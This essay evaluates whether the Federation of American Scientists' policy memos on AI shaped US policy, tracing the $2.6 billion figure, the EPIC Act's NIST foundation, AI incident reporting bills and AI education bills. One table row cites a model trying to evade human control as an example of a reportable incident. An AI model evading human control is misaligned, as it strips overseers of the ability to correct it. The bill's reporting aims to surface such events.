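FAS's *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* offers a useful standard for judging such arrangements. It notes that Coca-Cola funded research on obesity and diet through a foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. To prevent similar conflicts at NIST, it recommends that donors disclose their interests, give up any say in how projects are managed and never remain anonymous. FAS meets the last condition by naming the Kapor Foundation, and could meet the others by publishing the terms of the support.

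Outside advisers provided one check on FAS's control of the trust and fairness sprint by helping to identify the most pressing opportunities. Another check is that FAS publishes authors who disagree with each other. It acknowledges that experts in the 2023 sprint disagreed about how much risk biological design tools pose, and it published both Crook's plan for self-governance and Moulange and Rose's plan for government testing.

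Opinions vary less on whether the government should act at all. Anyone who thought Congress should leave AI alone, for instance, had little to submit to the 2024 sprint.

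## Have the memos changed policy?

According to FAS's Day One Project page, the project and its authors have "inspired" over $2.6 billion in federal investment, eight new federal initiatives and four executive actions. FAS does not break these figures down or explain how it decides what a memo has inspired. Most of the money probably went to one agency.

### The $2.6 billion

In his March 2024 essay for FAS, Correa credits Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling's Day One memo with laying out the case for ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research. He puts the agency's funding at over $2.5 billion. If the total includes that sum, ARPA-H accounts for about 96% of it, and all the other memos combined account for roughly $100 million.

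Stebbins and Ling were not the first to suggest such an agency. By 2019 the Suzanne Wright Foundation, a pancreatic cancer charity, was lobbying the White House for a health version of DARPA, the military research agency, and Ling was advising that campaign. President Biden asked Congress for ARPA-H in 2021, and Congress first funded it in 2022. Stebbins and Ling deserve credit for having a detailed plan ready when Biden took office, but nobody knows how much of the agency's $2.5 billion Congress would have provided without the memo.

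Correa's other examples are smaller or more cautiously worded. He writes that a memo on "focused research organizations" led to a network of research groups, but philanthropists support it. He says Shum's memo on leaded aviation fuel laid the groundwork "in part" for the EPA's finding, a more careful claim than "inspired".

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that a memo helped cause a policy would be an official's statement that they acted because of the memo, or a bill that copied an unusual detail from it. Most of the available evidence is weaker. FAS may endorse a bill that somebody else wrote, and a bill may resemble a memo because both borrow from an older idea. A meeting between a memo's author and a congressional office shows only that the author had a chance to persuade someone.

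Three proposals from the 2024 sprint have close counterparts in Congress, so they offer the best chance of finding an effect.

| | NIST foundation | Incident reporting | AI education |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAS's endorsement | Endorsed the 2024 bill | Supports a national database | Endorsed one of the bills in 2024 |
| Resemblance | Close, but both follow older foundations | Partial | Partial, mainly on teacher training |
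| Documented contact with Congress | FAS supplied a statement for the bill's launch | ARI publicly pushed for the 2024 bill | None on record beyond the endorsement |
| Furthest stage on record | Committee approval in 2024 | Committee approval in 2024 and 2026 | Committee approval in 2024 and 2026 |
| Known to be law | No | No | No |

### The NIST foundation

FAS's memo proposes a foundation that could raise private money for NIST. The memo must have come out in June 2024, because it cites a paper from that month and Dutta's announcement shows that FAS had published all 15 memos by 28 June.

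The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, which would create such a foundation, reached the House on 7 June. Even if FAS published the memo on 1 June, a week is too short to draft a bill and recruit dozens of supporters. The supporters listed in House Science Committee Democrats' *The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act* (2024) include Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, four former directors of NIST, and Correa, who praises the bill on behalf of FAS.

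FAS was therefore in touch with the bill's supporters by the time of its launch and could have shared its ideas with them before publishing, but there is no sign that it did. FAS's letter to Congress that April was about NIST's budget for AI, not a foundation. The idea was also familiar, since NIST had discussed the potential of foundations in a 2019 report that FAS's memo quotes.

The memo and the bill would both create an independent non-profit organisation with a board drawn from several sectors and the power to accept donations. This similarity is unsurprising, because Congress had already created foundations for other science agencies and the memo uses them as models. The memo, however, would give donors no say in how projects are managed. The version of the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025) would require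 only "appropriate limits" on donors' power to decide how the foundation uses their money.

The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 13 June 2024, according to Open States (2024), but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it on 1 April 2025, with a matching bill in the Senate. ARI and the Institute for Progress are still among the supporters listed in the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senator Coons, colleagues introduce bipartisan, bicameral bill to create foundation* (2025), but FAS is not.

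The House version of the EPIC Act, H.R. 2582, had gained seven cosponsors by January 2026, four of them Republicans. The official record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) shows no action after the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. The committee approved ten AI bills in June 2026, but the EPIC Act was not among them.

### Incident reporting

ARI's memo of 25 June 2024 proposed a voluntary hub at NIST where people could report AI incidents. Others had already made similar proposals. A year earlier, Virtualization Review (2023) reported that FAS itself had written to the White House recommending a federal incident database run by the Department of Homeland Security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had also published *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which called for some reporting to be mandatory. In the Senate, Mark Warner and Thom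 Tillis had proposed the Secure AI Act, which would expand two federal systems for tracking software vulnerabilities. Croxton and colleagues discuss that bill in their memo.

Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) in the U.S. House three months after the memo. The earlier Secure AI Act probably explains the bill better than the memo does. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, describes the House bill as a companion to the Secure AI Act, which is older than his memo. In *Ross, Beyer Introduce Legislation to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Security*, published by her office, Ross thanks Warner and Tillis for their collaboration.

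The bill may even have been circulating before the memo came out. *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, is dated 20 May and already names the bill. ITIF may have updated the page later, so the date is only weak evidence.

The 2024 bill was also more modest than the memo. It would have required NIST to update its existing vulnerability database and study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) backed it anyway and pressed Congress for further progress before the end of the year. The House Science Committee approved the bill, but it did not become law either. In *Passed Out of House Science Committee*, from Rep. Deborah Ross' office, the sponsors credit neither FAS nor ARI.

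Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reissued the proposal in January 2025 for the new Congress and the Trump administration, according to its *Policy Recommendations*, and paired it with a request for $47.7 million for NIST's work on AI. FAS hopes its authors will persist in this way, although ARI would probably have lobbied Congress without a sprint.

Two more bills appeared in June 2026. Ross and her cosponsors introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9333, on 18 June, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0. The committee met on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The same day, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, which would make reporting compulsory.

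| | ARI's memo | Ross's bill (H.R. 9333) | Moran's bill (H.R. 9477) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Voluntary | Voluntary | Mandatory, within seven days |
| Who receives reports | Probably NIST | NIST, or a university or research institution it chooses | The Commerce Department |
| What people report | Events that caused harm, and hazards likely to cause it | Flaws in AI systems, whether or not they have caused harm | Dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human control |
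| Protection for those who report | Anonymity outside the hub's staff; legal protection for whistleblowers | None specified | Material created only to prepare a report cannot be used against the developer in court |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | None | Up to $2 million per violation |

Ross's 2026 bill is closer to ARI's memo than her 2024 bill was. NIST would run a reporting programme with a national database, rather than only study the need for one. But the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) separates flaws from incidents. A company that found a dangerous capability during testing could probably report it as a flaw. A market crash caused by a trading system would be an incident, and for incidents NIST would only have to consider whether a voluntary tracking system was useful and worth its cost. The bill therefore puts off much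 of what ARI wanted. It also provides no money for the programme and gives NIST three years to report to Congress.

Companies have little incentive to report incidents voluntarily, as the memo proposed, so Moran's bill would require them to. The Commerce Department would also have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Two Democrats had cosponsored the bill by late August, according to PolicyRisk (2026).

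In some ways Moran's bill looks more like the sprint's memo on an early warning system, and Moran calls the bill an early-warning mechanism. But PYMNTS's reporting suggests that it came more directly from a broad draft AI law that two other representatives had released earlier that month. The draft included mandatory reporting to the Commerce Department, and Moran thought that part would have a better chance as a separate bill.

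FAS is one of several groups in this debate. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a new call by The Future Society for a national incident database, and names FAS as a supporter alongside the Center for Data Innovation and a Stanford University institute.

### AI education

In September 2024, FAS announced that the House Science Committee had approved three AI bills that FAS endorsed. FAS said it had judged the bills on their strengths, and did not claim that its memos had led to them.

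The announcement identifies the bills inconsistently. It lists an "Expanding AI Voices Act" and an "Expand AI Act" under the same number, H.R. 9403, but then describes the NSF AI Education Act as the third bill. H.R. 9403 was the Expanding AI Voices Act, and the NSF AI Education Act was H.R. 9402.

That education bill is the one most like the sprint's memos. Like the two memos on teacher training, it would work through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which could pay for scholarships and teachers' professional development. But Senator Maria Cantwell had introduced a Senate bill of the same name in May 2024, before FAS published the memos.

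The committee's June 2026 package included the NSF AI Education Act and the LIFT AI Act, which would fund teaching materials and teacher training in AI for schools. The committee approved the first bill 33–0 and the second 34–1.

These similarities are weak evidence of influence. Teacher training is an obvious proposal for AI in schools, and the NSF already supports science education. A match on a more unusual proposal would be more convincing, but the House Science Committee's summaries of the two bills include neither the memos' $500 million programme of state grants nor their protection for students with disabilities from monitoring software. One of the bills would support research on AI in education, as the memo on faster classroom studies recommended, but through the NSF rather than the Education Department's research institute.

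FAS's endorsement was not enough to get the Expanding AI Voices Act passed either. The bill would have written into law an NSF programme that helps historically Black colleges and similar institutions build up AI research. In June 2026 Representative Valerie Foushee tried to add that programme to the NSF AI Education Act, but the committee voted her amendment down.

In April 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals in the American Leadership in AI Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) includes versions of the incident reporting bill, the LIFT AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act, but no NIST foundation. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) traces the package to a House task force of 24 members, which consulted more than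 100 experts. Some of those experts may have read or written FAS's memos, but the memos would have been a small part of what the task force heard.

### The 2023 and 2026 batches

No bill, agency rule or state law has a documented link to the 2023 memos on AI and biology. Most of the memos relied on President Biden's executive order on AI. This made them easier to use while the order was in force, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Officials could still adopt the ideas, but they would need a different legal or political reason to do so.

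The trust and fairness memos have no documented uptake either, but it is too early to expect much. FAS published them in June 2026, when most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions. Most legislatures will first be able to act on the memos aimed at states in the sessions that begin in early 2027.

### Does informing legislators work at all?

An experiment can show what would have happened without a memo, which counting bills cannot. The best one tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects researchers with congressional offices working on related issues. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues randomly assigned congressional offices interested in child and family policy to either the programme or a comparison group. They also randomly assigned researchers.

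Offices in the programme came to value research more as a way of understanding issues, and they used it more in the bills they introduced. This is good evidence that outsiders can affect what legislators write. But the programme relied on continuing contact between researchers and staff, so the trial does not show that publishing a memo would have the same effect. Using research in a bill also does not mean the bill will become law, and AI policy attracts far more corporate lobbying than most child and family policy does.

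Nobody appears to have published a sustained criticism of FAS's sprints, but researchers have criticized the general approach. Oliver and Cairney (2019), in *The Dos and Don'ts of Influencing Policy*, reviewed the advice that academics receive on influencing policy. Much of that advice, such as writing readably, building relationships and being "entrepreneurial", would be familiar to an FAS author. They argue that it leaves harder dilemmas unresolved, including how far academics should go to get their way. A well-written memo can also fail because officials have little time and many competing demands, or because they don't want to solve the problem that the author has chosen.

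Defenders of memo-writing can argue that adoption is the wrong test, or at least not the only one, because the work also trains authors. In the 2021 trial, researchers in the programme learned more about policy and became more involved in it, which gives this argument some support. Wickerson is one example of someone who stayed in policy work, going from an FAS accelerator to a job at FAS.

Memos can also keep ideas ready until officials want them. ARPA-H is the best example, and ARI could reissue its incident proposal within weeks of the 2024 election because it had already done most of the writing. I give this argument weight, but it is hard to disprove, since officials could still take up any memo they have ignored so far. FAS could make the claim testable by publishing what happened to each of its memos, including those that had no effect.
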